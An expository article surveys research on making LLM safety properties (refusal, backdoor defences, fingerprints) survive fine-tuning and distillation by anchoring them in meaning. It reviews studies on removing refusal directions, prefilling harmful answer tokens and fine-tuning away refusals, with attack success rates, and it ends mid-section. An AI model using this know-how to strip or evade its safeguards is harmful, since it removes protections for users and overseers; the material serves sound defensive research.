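# Anchoring safety-relevant properties of language models in meaning rather than surface features

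## The claim and the terms it needs

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers give these models safety-relevant properties, such as refusing to help with a crime or carrying a mark that identifies the model's maker. Most of these properties are stored in the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Other people often change those weights, for example when a customer trains the model further on company documents. A rival may also train a smaller model on the original's answers. Some researchers propose making the properties last by anchoring them in meaning, so that they depend on what a text means rather than on particular words, tokens or phrasings.

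### Four properties

Refusal is declining a request, usually because answering would do harm. Researchers commonly measure it by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing, so a lower rate is better.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a trigger is present. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes triggers made of specific tokens from triggers made of meaning, such as any question about a certain politician. Some defences look for irregularities in the suspect model and train them away. Others run a trusted model beside it and override suspicious output. The property worth preserving here is the defence, since a long-lived backdoor is usually a danger.

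A fingerprint is an implanted or natural trace that someone can use to identify a model or its descendants. Owners want fingerprints for cases like one in January 2024, when an anonymous user posted a large model on the sharing site Hugging Face. The head of Mistral confirmed that it was an internal model, which an employee of a business partner had leaked. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) recount the case in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*. They distinguish intrinsic fingerprints, which an examiner reads from a model without altering it, from invasive ones, which the owner writes into the weights. One invasive kind is a benign backdoor, which the owner checks by entering a secret phrase and looking for a predetermined reply.

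A steering vector is a list of numbers that an operator adds to a model's internal state while the model runs, for example to make it more truthful or more likely to refuse. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that steering usually needs less data than retraining and leaves the weights unchanged. Steering therefore has a slightly different durability problem, which is that the model may change while the vector stays fixed, and the old vector may then push the model the wrong way.

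### Inside the model, and how others change it

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Each layer of the network then revises these vectors. The vector for a token at a given layer is a hidden state; in Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, it has 4,096 entries. At the top, the model converts the last hidden state *h* into a probability for every token it could write next:

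*p* = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

Here *W* and *b* are learned weights, and softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one.

Researchers often find that a concept or behaviour corresponds to a direction in this space, a vector whose strength in the hidden state tracks the concept. The simplest way to find one is to subtract averages. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, obtained a truthfulness direction by subtracting the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones. The refusal direction is the average for harmful or refused prompts minus the average for harmless or answered ones. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that removing this direction largely stops chat models from refusing, and adding it makes them refuse harmless requests. *There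 Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a single direction does not fully explain refusal. Steering with a direction *v* means replacing *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength of the change. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property, such as harmfulness, from the hidden state without changing it.

A surface feature is a property of a text's form, such as a word, a token sequence, the language or the layout, and it can change while the meaning stays the same. A meaning-level representation is a pattern in the hidden states that stays nearly fixed when someone rewords a text and changes when the meaning changes. *Invariant Atoms* (Ahtesham and Zhong, 2026) looks for such patterns by making both kinds of edit to the same text and comparing how the hidden state moves.

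Fine-tuning changes a trained model's weights by training it further on new data. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are prompts paired with desired answers, and training makes those answers more probable. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a version that trains far fewer numbers. It leaves each large weight matrix unchanged and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices. A rank-8 correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix requires learning 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the about 16.8 million in the full matrix.

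Distillation trains a student model to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) studies a well-known case in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained existing smaller models on 800,000 samples curated with its reasoning model R1. Such a student is trained only on text and never receives the teacher's hidden states, so any property it picks up from the teacher has to come through the text.

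### The claim and the argument for it

Retention is the strength of a property after the weights change, divided by its strength before. The testable claim is that if two properties of a model start with equal strength and undergo the same further training, one tied to a meaning-level representation will have higher retention than one tied to a surface feature.

The condition of equal strength matters because retention is a ratio. A rule whose refusal rate falls from 90% to 45% has a retention of 0.5, and one whose refusal rate falls from 20% to 18% has a retention of 0.9, but the first still protects better.

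Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) state the general position in *LASA*, which presents a way of training refusals that carry over between languages. They argue that alignment should anchor safety understanding "not in surface text" but in the model's "language-agnostic semantic space". Das and colleagues similarly hypothesise that a backdoor trigger based on meaning spreads more diffusely through a model than trigger tokens do, and so is harder to remove.

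The reasoning behind the claim goes roughly like this:

1. A model forms its representations of meaning mostly in pretraining, its first and longest round of training, and uses them for almost everything it does.
2. Fine-tuning teaches a new task, and the new task also requires understanding text. Training that damaged the representations would hurt the new task too, so it should leave them largely intact.
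3. Nothing comparable protects a link between one particular phrase and one response.
4. A property that depends on the representations of meaning should therefore outlast a property that depends on a phrase.

There is decent evidence that fine-tuning leaves representations largely intact. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, concluded that fine-tuning rarely alters underlying capabilities and typically adds a minimal "wrapper" on top. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained a small Google model on four tasks and compared its hidden states before and after. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed at 0.96 or above.

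Studies of probes have found similar results. Du and colleagues trained truthfulness probes on a base model, which has only been pretrained, and applied them unchanged to its post-trained versions. The probes' accuracy was within four percentage points of that of probes trained directly on those versions. Tsatsos did the same with probes for harmful requests in four model families, measuring AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the distilled and instruction-tuned successors, but AUC on the main test set changed by less than 0.03.

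High overall similarity can hide larger changes in finer features, though. When Chopra broke the same hidden states into such features, similarity fell as low as 0.557 in a late layer. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own answers, turned a direction much further, with a mean cosine of 0.45 (roughly 63 degrees) between old and new. Tsatsos, however, found reinforcement-learning checkpoints whose hidden states had hardly moved, so the amount of change probably depends a lot on the training run.

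The premise about phrases looks shakier. If the new data never contain the phrase, training is unlikely to disturb the link either. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for this doubt. It studies a minimal memory in which every fact has a key, and all keys share a common component of adjustable strength. As the model learned new facts, recall of the old ones collapsed when the common component was large, but eroded only slowly when it was small. By that logic, a representation that every task uses is also exposed to every task's updates. The paper studied factual recall, and extending its result to safety is a guess, but wide use may well expose a representation to damage as well as protect it.

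### A model can recognise harm and still answer

Even if the representation survives, fine-tuning can still change the behaviour by rewriting the readout, the learned link from an internal representation to the behaviour. The inference from a surviving representation to a surviving behaviour is the weakest step in the argument. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network.

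Whether a model represents a request as harmful is distinct from whether it refuses the request. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined hidden states at two places in a prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, harmful requests tended to cluster together whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the end of the prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the instruction, requests clustered by whether the model would refuse them.

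Zhao and colleagues then added a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the prompt could cause harm. Pushing the hidden states along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from no to yes. Pushing them along the refusal direction makes a model refuse, but it generally left the answer at no. They also found that the internal signal of harm was largely unchanged in models fine-tuned to accept harmful instructions.

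*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the same split in six models from four families. After harmful fine-tuning, refusal fell to almost nothing, but a probe trained on the intact model still ranked most harmful prompts above harmless ones. The surviving signal comes from pretraining rather than safety training, since base models with no safety training separated the same prompts almost as well. The probe's old cut-off also stopped working in most cases, because the whole range of scores had shifted in one direction.

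A slide like that can make a model stop refusing harmful prompts. Suppose a model refuses whenever the score *w·h* exceeds a threshold *t*, and training adds the same vector *s* to every hidden state without changing *w*. The prompts keep their relative positions, and every score changes by *w·s*. The gap between a harmful and a harmless prompt therefore stays the same, and a recalibrated probe separates them as well as before. But if *w·s* is negative and large enough in magnitude, all the harmful prompts drop below *t* and the model answers them.

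Palit and colleagues observed a common shift of this sort in factual recall. Old facts became unreadable, partly came back as training on new facts continued, and then slowly eroded. The shift caused the initial collapse, and its reversal caused the partial recovery. Changes to individual facts caused the later erosion, which was the lasting loss. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) had earlier introduced the term "spurious forgetting" for drops in performance that leave the knowledge in place. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) attributes spurious forgetting to a link to the output that is only a few tokens deep. The knowledge a safeguard relies on may be easier to restore if it is hidden rather than erased, but until then the model answers harmful requests.

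*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) also provides a fairly direct counterexample. It used probes on internal states to train safety into models, which is close to what the claim recommends. Further fine-tuning on only harmless data raised one such model's score for harmful answers from 0.09 to 0.83, while Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had ordinary safety training, stayed at 0.12. The comparison isn't clean, because the probe-trained safety was a small LoRA correction to a model that had already lost its refusals, and later training may have overridden that correction. Still, the argument needs the extra premise that the readout lasts along with the representation, which could hold for some properties but not others.

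### Rewording robustness and retention

Rewording robustness is how well a property holds when the input changes in form but not in meaning. It is easy to confuse with retention. Xu and colleagues, for example, call a fingerprint robust if it withstands both changes to the model, such as fine-tuning, and changes to the input. Yang and colleagues lead with results on languages absent from their safety training. These results test rewording robustness but provide little evidence about retention.

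A hypothetical example with invented numbers shows how the two differ. Two copies of one model each refuse 90 of 100 harmful requests. One follows a word-list rule and refuses any request that contains a listed word. The other follows a recognised-harm rule and refuses whenever its internal representation of harm is strong enough. In one test, an experimenter paraphrases the requests to avoid the listed words and leaves the weights unchanged. In a separate test, the experimenter fine-tunes both copies on the same unrelated data and uses the original wording. The table gives two possible outcomes of the fine-tuning for the recognised-harm rule.

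| Rule | Refusals at the start | Refusals on paraphrases | Refusals after fine-tuning | Rewording robustness | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 90 | 27 | 63 | 27/90 = 0.30 | 63/90 = 0.70 |
| Recognised harm, readout survives | 90 | 81 | 81 | 81/90 = 0.90 | 81/90 = 0.90 |
| Recognised harm, readout does not survive | 90 | 81 | 18 | 81/90 = 0.90 | 18/90 = 0.20 |

The claim is true if and only if fine-tuning leaves the readout intact. The paraphrase test cannot be used to predict whether it will, because the score is 0.90 either way.

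Combining the tests carelessly can also exaggerate the difference in durability. Suppose the experimenter tries the fine-tuned copies on paraphrases only, and the word-list rule refuses 19 requests while the recognised-harm rule, with its readout intact, refuses 73. Dividing those counts by the original 90 gives 0.21 and 0.81, but most of that gap comes from the word-list rule's weakness to paraphrase, which was there before fine-tuning. Dividing them by each rule's own score on paraphrases before fine-tuning, 27 and 81, gives 0.70 and 0.90.

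## How meaning is told apart from wording inside a model

To test the claim, researchers need to tell which parts of a hidden state carry meaning. They usually take one sentence and edit it to produce a paraphrase and a similarly worded sentence with a different meaning. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong, 2026) starts with "What is the official language of France?", paraphrases it as "Which language holds official status in France?", and changes its meaning with "What is the national currency of France?" A meaning-level direction should respond strongly to the currency question and only weakly to the paraphrase.

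The overall distance between hidden states is too crude a measure to tell meaning from wording. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) found that meaning-preserving rewrites shifted a model's internal geometry strongly, sometimes more than meaning-changing edits did. This isn't very surprising, since changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase may replace nearly every word.

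Dasgupta and colleagues instead score each direction *v* by a ratio:

λ(*v*) = (*v*ᵀ*S*_change *v*) / (*v*ᵀ*S*_para *v*)

λ is the average squared movement of the hidden state along *v* under meaning-changing edits, divided by the same average under paraphrases. If meaning changes typically move the state by three units along *v* and paraphrases by one, λ is 9. The researchers found the directions with the highest λ for each of 1,400 groups of sentences in nine models. They then replaced a hidden state's component along those directions with the component from another sentence, and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities using KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The divergence was 0.03 to 0.05 when the other sentence was a paraphrase, 0.34 to 0.43 when it was a related sentence with a different meaning, and about 0.98 when it was unrelated.

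The figure for paraphrases is low partly because the method picks directions along which paraphrases barely differ. Swapping the leftover part of the hidden state also changed the output, even between paraphrases, so that part probably holds some meaning too.

### Concepts as directions

Looking for directions assumes some form of the linear representation hypothesis, roughly the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in hidden-state space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace modern interest in it to a 2013 finding that, in word vectors, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". They count two new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

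The strong version, that every feature is a direction, has clear counterexamples. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and others arrange numbers in a spiral. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* calls the strong version "almost certainly false", but accepts that directions approximate many features well. The weak version, that some features are directions, has plenty of support but is hard to refute, because a defender can reply that the claim doesn't cover the feature that failed. The survey therefore proposes limiting each such claim to one model, layer, feature and dataset.

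In a model trained on the board game Othello, probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were right only 62% to 75% of the time, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" were right 99% of the time. The model encoded this information linearly, but researchers had first looked for it under the wrong description. A probe for harmfulness could fail for the same reason.

The survey also distinguishes between a model forming a representation, which a probe can detect, and using it, which only an intervention on the hidden states can establish.

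### Shared meaning across languages

Translation is a harder test than paraphrase, since a sentence and its translation may have no tokens in common. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, proposed that a model maps different languages, code and arithmetic into one shared space in its middle layers. They compared 5,260 English sentences with their Chinese translations in four models. Hidden states were more similar for translations than for mismatched sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. When Llama-3 processed Chinese text, its hidden states from about layer 17 to layer 31 were also closer to the English translation of the next token than to the Chinese token. Interventions with English words changed the output for other kinds of input in predictable ways, so the model seems to use the shared space.

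Later work has shown that raw similarity scores can easily mislead. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) found that Finnish sentences grew more similar to random English sentences in the middle layers too, because the model pushes all its representations into a small region. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) found that random pairs of programs had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.74 in every layer of three models, and that differences in text length further distorted the comparison. Once they corrected for both problems, no single programming language was central. Wu and colleagues' main result doesn't depend on raw scores because they subtracted a baseline for mismatched sentences, but many less rigorous claims about hubs might depend on them.

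The best recent evidence comes from interventions. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) computed a negation direction from 150 negated sentences and their positive counterparts, then added or subtracted it while six models translated other sentences. Adding the direction computed from English alone inserted a negation in 48% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the source language, and subtracting it removed one in 77% to 99%. Random directions typically did neither. The effect also extended beyond words like "not". In 44 cases a model had translated a negated Chinese sentence with a word such as "unwilling", and subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 68% of them.

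Sharing across languages is not enough to show that a representation is about meaning. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that models also share mechanisms for syntax, which is a matter of form. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) notes that the models also keep language-specific information alongside the shared structure.

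The layer also matters a lot. *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence* (2026) gave Qwen3-32B the same logic problems in 15 formats. In the last layer, format explained 96.8% of the variance in hidden states, and logical content explained 3.2%. Form can be expected to dominate somewhat there because the last layer has to produce particular tokens, but anyone using a method like LASA has to choose the layer carefully.

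### How Invariant Atoms works

The directions in *Invariant Features* are local, meaning that each group of sentences has its own. Ahtesham and Zhong looked for a single set of directions, which they call invariant atoms, that would work for all sentences, and then checked whether it remained after further training.

Their data contain 1,400 original sentences, each with about 24 paraphrases and 21 meaning-changing edits. Let *z* be the hidden state at the last token of an original sentence, after rescaling each entry to a common range. Each edited version gives a displacement from it:

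Δ_para = *z*(paraphrase) − *z*(original)

Δ_change = *z*(changed sentence) − *z*(original)

The atoms are the 256 columns of a matrix *A*. A learned encoder describes each meaning change by a sparse code, a list of 256 coefficients of which only the 32 largest in magnitude stay nonzero:

α = TopK(*W*Δ_change + *b*, 32)

Training adjusts *A*, *W* and *b* to make two losses small:

*L*_reconstruct = average of ‖Δ_change − *A*α‖²

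*L*_suppress = average of ‖*A*ᵀΔ_para‖²

The reconstruction loss is low when a weighted sum of a few atoms reproduces the movement caused by a change of meaning. The suppression loss is low when paraphrases cause little movement along any atom. A third term, ‖*A*ᵀ*A* − *I*‖², penalizes atoms that duplicate one another. A second version of the method scales the shared atoms up or down for each sentence without changing their directions.

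Ahtesham and Zhong scored the atoms by dividing their squared response to each meaning change by their average squared response to paraphrases of the same sentence. A score above 1 means that the atoms respond more to changes in meaning than to changes in wording. On held-out edits, the shared atoms scored between 1.05 and 2.05 across seven models. Principal components, the directions along which the meaning-changing displacements vary most, scored between 0.58 and 0.93, and random directions scored between 0.57 and 0.86. When training used the reconstruction loss alone, the atoms' score fell to between 0.58 and 1.02. Most of the selectivity therefore comes from explicitly penalising the response to paraphrases, and a method that only compresses hidden states won't produce it.

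The average hides large differences between kinds of edit. Negation was the easiest to detect, with scores of up to 4.82. Entity swaps scored only 0.49 to 0.68 in the six models with a breakdown by kind of edit, so the atoms responded less to a changed entity than to a paraphrase. This weakness is worrying for safety because a request to synthesise aspirin and a request to synthesise a nerve agent may differ only in the entity.

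The atoms affect what a model writes. Removing the 32 active atoms from the hidden state of a changed sentence closed a median of 7% to 29% of the gap between its next-token distribution and that of the original sentence, depending on the model. Equally large changes along inactive atoms closed almost none of it. The individual atoms are less certain, because five training runs from the same starting point recovered similar sets, but only 24% to 47% of matched atoms had a cosine similarity above 0.9.

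### The atoms after further training

Ahtesham and Zhong then made two modified versions of each model. The first was a rank-8 LoRA fine-tune on 10,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. The second was a distilled LoRA variant, trained on the same examples and on the unmodified model's output probabilities. They applied the atoms learned on the base model, unchanged, to both versions.

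One measure was drift, the cosine similarity between the representations of the same sentence before and after training. The other was a classifier trained on the base model to sort edits into seven types of meaning change, such as negation or a new quantity. The table gives the results for fine-tuning. In the last two columns, the first figure is the classifier's accuracy on the base model and the second its accuracy on the fine-tuned model.

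| Model | Drift cosine, raw states | Drift cosine, shared atoms | Accuracy on atoms | Accuracy on principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.770 | 0.811 | 0.849, 0.852 | 0.849, 0.852 |
| LLaMA | 0.906 | 0.942 | 0.872, 0.873 | 0.876, 0.876 |
| Gemma | 0.964 | 0.977 | 0.868, 0.866 | 0.879, 0.876 |
| Qwen | 0.938 | 0.960 | 0.866, 0.861 | 0.866, 0.864 |
| GLM | 0.938 | 0.966 | 0.869, 0.866 | 0.870, 0.869 |
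| DeepSeek | 0.872 | 0.889 | 0.851, 0.851 | 0.854, 0.850 |
| Falcon | 0.928 | 0.954 | 0.857, 0.850 | 0.861, 0.851 |

The atoms drifted less than the raw hidden states in every model, and the classifier lost at most 0.7 percentage points. Drift was even smaller after distillation. At first sight, these results match the claim's prediction.

But the classifier did about as well on principal components, which are not especially insensitive to paraphrase. Their largest loss was one point, and their average loss was almost the same as that of the atoms. The information needed to tell negation from a change of date survived the training everywhere it was tested. This is encouraging for representations in general, but it gives no reason to prefer meaning-level directions.

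The drift results show an advantage only over raw states, because the comparison includes neither principal components nor random projections. Projecting onto a few directions can raise the cosine by itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hidden state has 4,096 entries and a squared length of 100, of which 80 lies along 256 high-variance directions. Fine-tuning adds a perpendicular change with a squared length of 20, spread evenly over all the dimensions. The cosine between the old and new states is then √(100/120), or 0.91. Within the 256 directions, the change has a squared length of only 1.25, and the cosine is √(80/81.25), or 0.99. This increase has nothing to do with meaning. Training started the atoms from principal components, so this effect could well account for some of their measured stability.

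The training was also light, running for 300 steps of 32 examples each, slightly less than one pass through the data, and it trained only small corrections to the weights. In the distilled variant, the student started as a copy of its teacher, and half of its loss pulled it towards the teacher's outputs. That is much gentler than training a different, smaller model on a teacher's text. Neither experiment measured refusals or any other safety behaviour, so they don't show whether a readout would have kept working.

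The atoms are more robust to rewording than principal components are. Ahtesham and Zhong matched each held-out paraphrase to the most similar of the 1,400 original sentences. The match was correct 29% to 46% of the time with the atoms and 20% to 29% with principal components, and the atoms did better in all seven models. So a representation can be clearly more robust to rewording without being more robust to a change of weights.

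*Invariant Features* tested whether signatures made from meaning-level directions could identify which model a set of hidden states came from, and compared them with signatures made from principal components. Averaged over four models, accuracy with meaning-level directions fell from 95.45% to 94.20% after fine-tuning and to 92.25% after distillation. With principal components, it fell from 86.08% to 83.98% and 81.25%. Meaning-level directions therefore kept 0.99 of their original accuracy after fine-tuning, against 0.98 for principal components, and 0.97 against 0.94 after distillation. The difference is in the direction the claim predicts, but it is small, and the two methods were not equally accurate to begin with.

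Training can change the hidden states even when the atoms stay stable. A classifier given the atom signatures was 81% to 99% accurate at telling whether they came from the base, fine-tuned or distilled version of a model. Principal components and random projections gave nearly the same accuracy, so Ahtesham and Zhong don't claim that atoms are especially good for identifying versions. Keeping only the 32 largest coordinates of each signature cut the accuracy to between 59% and 86%, which suggests that many of the traces of training are in the smaller coordinates.

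### Who decides what counts as a paraphrase

All these results depend on the sentences that the researchers labelled as paraphrases. A Mistral model wrote the main set, so Ahtesham and Zhong had a Qwen model write another and tested whether the atoms carried over. Atoms learned from Mistral's sentences were 1.09 to 1.75 times as selective when tested on Qwen's. Atoms learned from Qwen's sentences kept only 31% to 71% of their selectivity when tested on Mistral's.

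The low ratios are less bad than they look, because atoms learned from Qwen's sentences started with very high scores. For Gemma's hidden states, the shared atoms' score fell from 8.94 to 2.79, which was still above the 1.42 for atoms learned from Mistral's sentences and tested on more of them. The most likely explanation is that Qwen wrote milder paraphrases or more obvious changes of meaning. Either way, selectivity scores depend partly on the test sentences, so scores from different datasets are hard to compare.

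A small external test set of 210 pairs contains edits of nearly equal size. Each meaning-changing edit alters a single word or short phrase, for example replacing the "hunting" behaviour of domestic cats with their "sleeping" behaviour. The two versions of the atoms had selectivity scores of 1.60 to 1.87 in the two models tested, compared with 1.29 and 1.36 for principal components. But random directions reached 1.32 and 1.54, so part of the selectivity came from the sentences themselves. Changes to the action were again much easier to detect than changes to the entity.

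Even with careful labelling, what counts as "surface" depends on the task. In the atoms' training data, a switch to a question, a command, or a formal or technical style counts as a paraphrase, while a change of "intent" counts as a change of meaning. These categories can overlap, since turning a question into a command can change what the speaker wants. *perturber* (2026), a tool that generates rewrites meant to preserve meaning, used a language model to judge whether they did. The model accepted all the formatting changes but only 74% of the word-level ones. It tended to classify the message as different when a rewrite added a persona or an emotional stance.

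Language can also be either form or content. Wu and colleagues treat it as form, and so does LASA, since a harmful request is just as harmful in another language. But the survey by Lee and colleagues lists the change from English to French among concepts that have their own linear direction. In a translation request, the target language is part of the content. If a model's owner builds a fingerprint that appears only on French text, translating the input into another language removes what the fingerprint depends on. Register and dialect are likewise form when someone asks for medical advice, but content when someone asks for a letter in a particular dialect or asks where a letter's writer grew up.

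*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations count as the same. For safety properties, the sensible choice is to define sameness by the property being studied. For example, an edit is a surface edit for refusal if it should leave the decision to refuse unchanged.

That choice means refusal requires something narrower than sensitivity to meaning. Changing a request for help with poisoning into one for help with arson changes the meaning completely, but the model should refuse both. A direction suited to refusal should therefore respond when an edit turns a harmful request into a harmless one, and ignore changes of wording and many other changes of meaning. None of the seven types of edit used to learn the atoms isolates the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

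## Refusal as usually trained, and what fine-tuning does to it

Developers usually train refusal without specifying which internal representation it should depend on. They show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing. Any change to the weights that produces the right answers satisfies the training objective. In practice, most of the change affects the first few words of the answer.

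### A few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested two chat models on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a Gemma chat model began 96.7% of its answers with "I am unable". The researchers then gave the base versions of both models, which had no safety training, the opening words of a refusal. The table shows the share of instructions each base model answered harmfully.

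| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Starting a base model's reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" made the model nearly as safe as a chat model. A base model can finish the refusal on its own because few people write those words and then give full instructions. Safety training can therefore take a shortcut by making that opening more probable without changing the rest of the model's behaviour.

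To find out whether real chat models had taken the shortcut, Qi and colleagues measured how much each chat model disagreed with its base model at every position of a harmful answer. For position *k*, the KL divergence is

KL(*k*) = Σ *p*_chat(*v* | *x*, *y*_<k) · log [ *p*_chat(*v* | *x*, *y*_<k) / *p*_base(*v* | *x*, *y*_<k) ]

Here *x* is the request, *y*_<k is the part of the harmful answer before position *k*, and the sum runs over every token *v* that could come next. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones, where the chat models predicted the next token much as the base models did.

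Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0, but gives each later token a probability of 1 given the ones before it. The whole answer has a probability of 0, so the model looks safe, but if the first token ever appears, the rest is certain to follow. Llama-2-7B-Chat was less extreme, but the attack success rate was 42.1% when five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place and 57.0% when forty were.

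Both models are now old, but *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow in this sense.

A model whose refusals are shallow could still recognise harm from the meaning of a request rather than its wording, and express its decision to refuse only through the opening words of its reply. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harm separately from refusal, which suggests that many models work this way. If so, the weakness is in how the model turns its recognition of harm into a refusal.

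### Losing refusals to harmless data

Fine-tuning on harmless data can damage a readout like this very quickly. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to write database queries and, in a separate run, to summarise conversations from the SAMSum dataset. After the first ten updates to the weights, the attack success rate had risen from 1.5% to 13.6% in the first run and 22.1% in the second. After more than 600 updates, it had reached only 14.9% and 25.5%.

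Qi and colleagues hypothesize that the chat model had learned to open harmless answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the fine-tuning examples went straight to the answer. The model's predictions for the first few tokens were therefore badly wrong, and training made large corrections there, which probably also changed the openings of refusals. This hypothesis fits the timing well.

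*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) notes that the attack success rate sometimes reaches its maximum after fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples. It argues that this fine-tuning disrupts a routing mechanism near the output, which would explain why refusal is easy to lose and easy to restore.

### Two remedies

One remedy is to train the model to recover. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples in which the answer starts out harmful and then switches abruptly to a refusal. Let *h*_≤k be the first *k* tokens of a harmful answer and *r* a refusal. Training minimises

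α · average of [−log *p*(*r* | *x*, *h*_≤k)] + (1 − α) · average of [−log *p*(*y*′ | *x*′)]

The second term uses harmless requests *x*′ with the model's own earlier answers *y*′ to keep the model useful. The researchers set α to 0.2. In half of the draws, *k* was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the other half it was a random number from 1 to 100. After this training, the attack success rate fell from 42.1–57.0% to 2.8–4.5% for answers that had already begun harmfully. The model's win rate against a reference model on ordinary instructions fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

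The other remedy changes the later fine-tuning instead. It replaces the usual loss with

*L* = −Σ (2/β_t) · log σ( β_t · log [ *p*_new(*y*_t) / *p*_old(*y*_t) ] )

where σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), *p*_old comes from the model before fine-tuning, and both probabilities are conditional on the text so far. This loss has the same gradient as the usual one, multiplied at each token by a weight:

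*w*_t = 2σ( β_t · log [ *p*_old(*y*_t) / *p*_new(*y*_t) ] )

The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the new model makes the token more probable than the old model did. A larger β_t makes it shrink faster. For example, if a token has become 2.7 times as probable, the weight is about 0.24 with β_t = 2 and 0.95 with β_t = 0.1. Qi and colleagues used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. Fine-tuning could therefore change most of the answer freely, but its effect on the opening tokens soon weakened.

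They combined this loss with a learning-rate warm-up, which makes the first ten updates smaller than usual. The table shows the two effects separately and includes the recovery-trained model, which received ordinary fine-tuning. All figures are attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which started at 1.5%.

| New training data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Warm-up only | Early tokens held, no warm-up | Early tokens held, warm-up | Recovery training first |
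|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Deliberately harmful answers | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% | 55.2% |

With harmless data, the warm-up alone provided nearly all of the safety benefit. Constraining the early tokens without it left the summarising model as unsafe as before. With deliberately harmful data, the constraint was essential. The warm-up had no effect by itself, but adding it to the constraint cut the rate from 29.1% to 4.6%. The constraint also lowered mathematics accuracy after fine-tuning to 37.4%, compared with 41.7% without it.

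These results are some evidence against the claim that meaning is the best anchor. The constrained loss protects the probabilities of five tokens, which are a surface feature, yet refusals survived fine-tuning very well under it. But it only works if whoever does the fine-tuning uses it. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could impose it, but someone who downloads the weights can use another loss.

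Recovery training is different because its effect is already in the weights that other people receive. After fine-tuning on summaries, the recovery-trained model avoided harmful answers on 97.9% of the instructions. Its retention was therefore at least 0.98, compared with 76.6/98.5 = 0.78 for the original chat model. Part of this gain may come from the extra safety examples alone, so a fair control would train a model on the same number of ordinary refusals. It's also unclear that recovery training anchors refusal in meaning. It teaches the model to refuse from many more positions in an answer, so if fine-tuning damages the readout at one position, the readout can still trigger a refusal at others.

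### Why training concentrates on the opening

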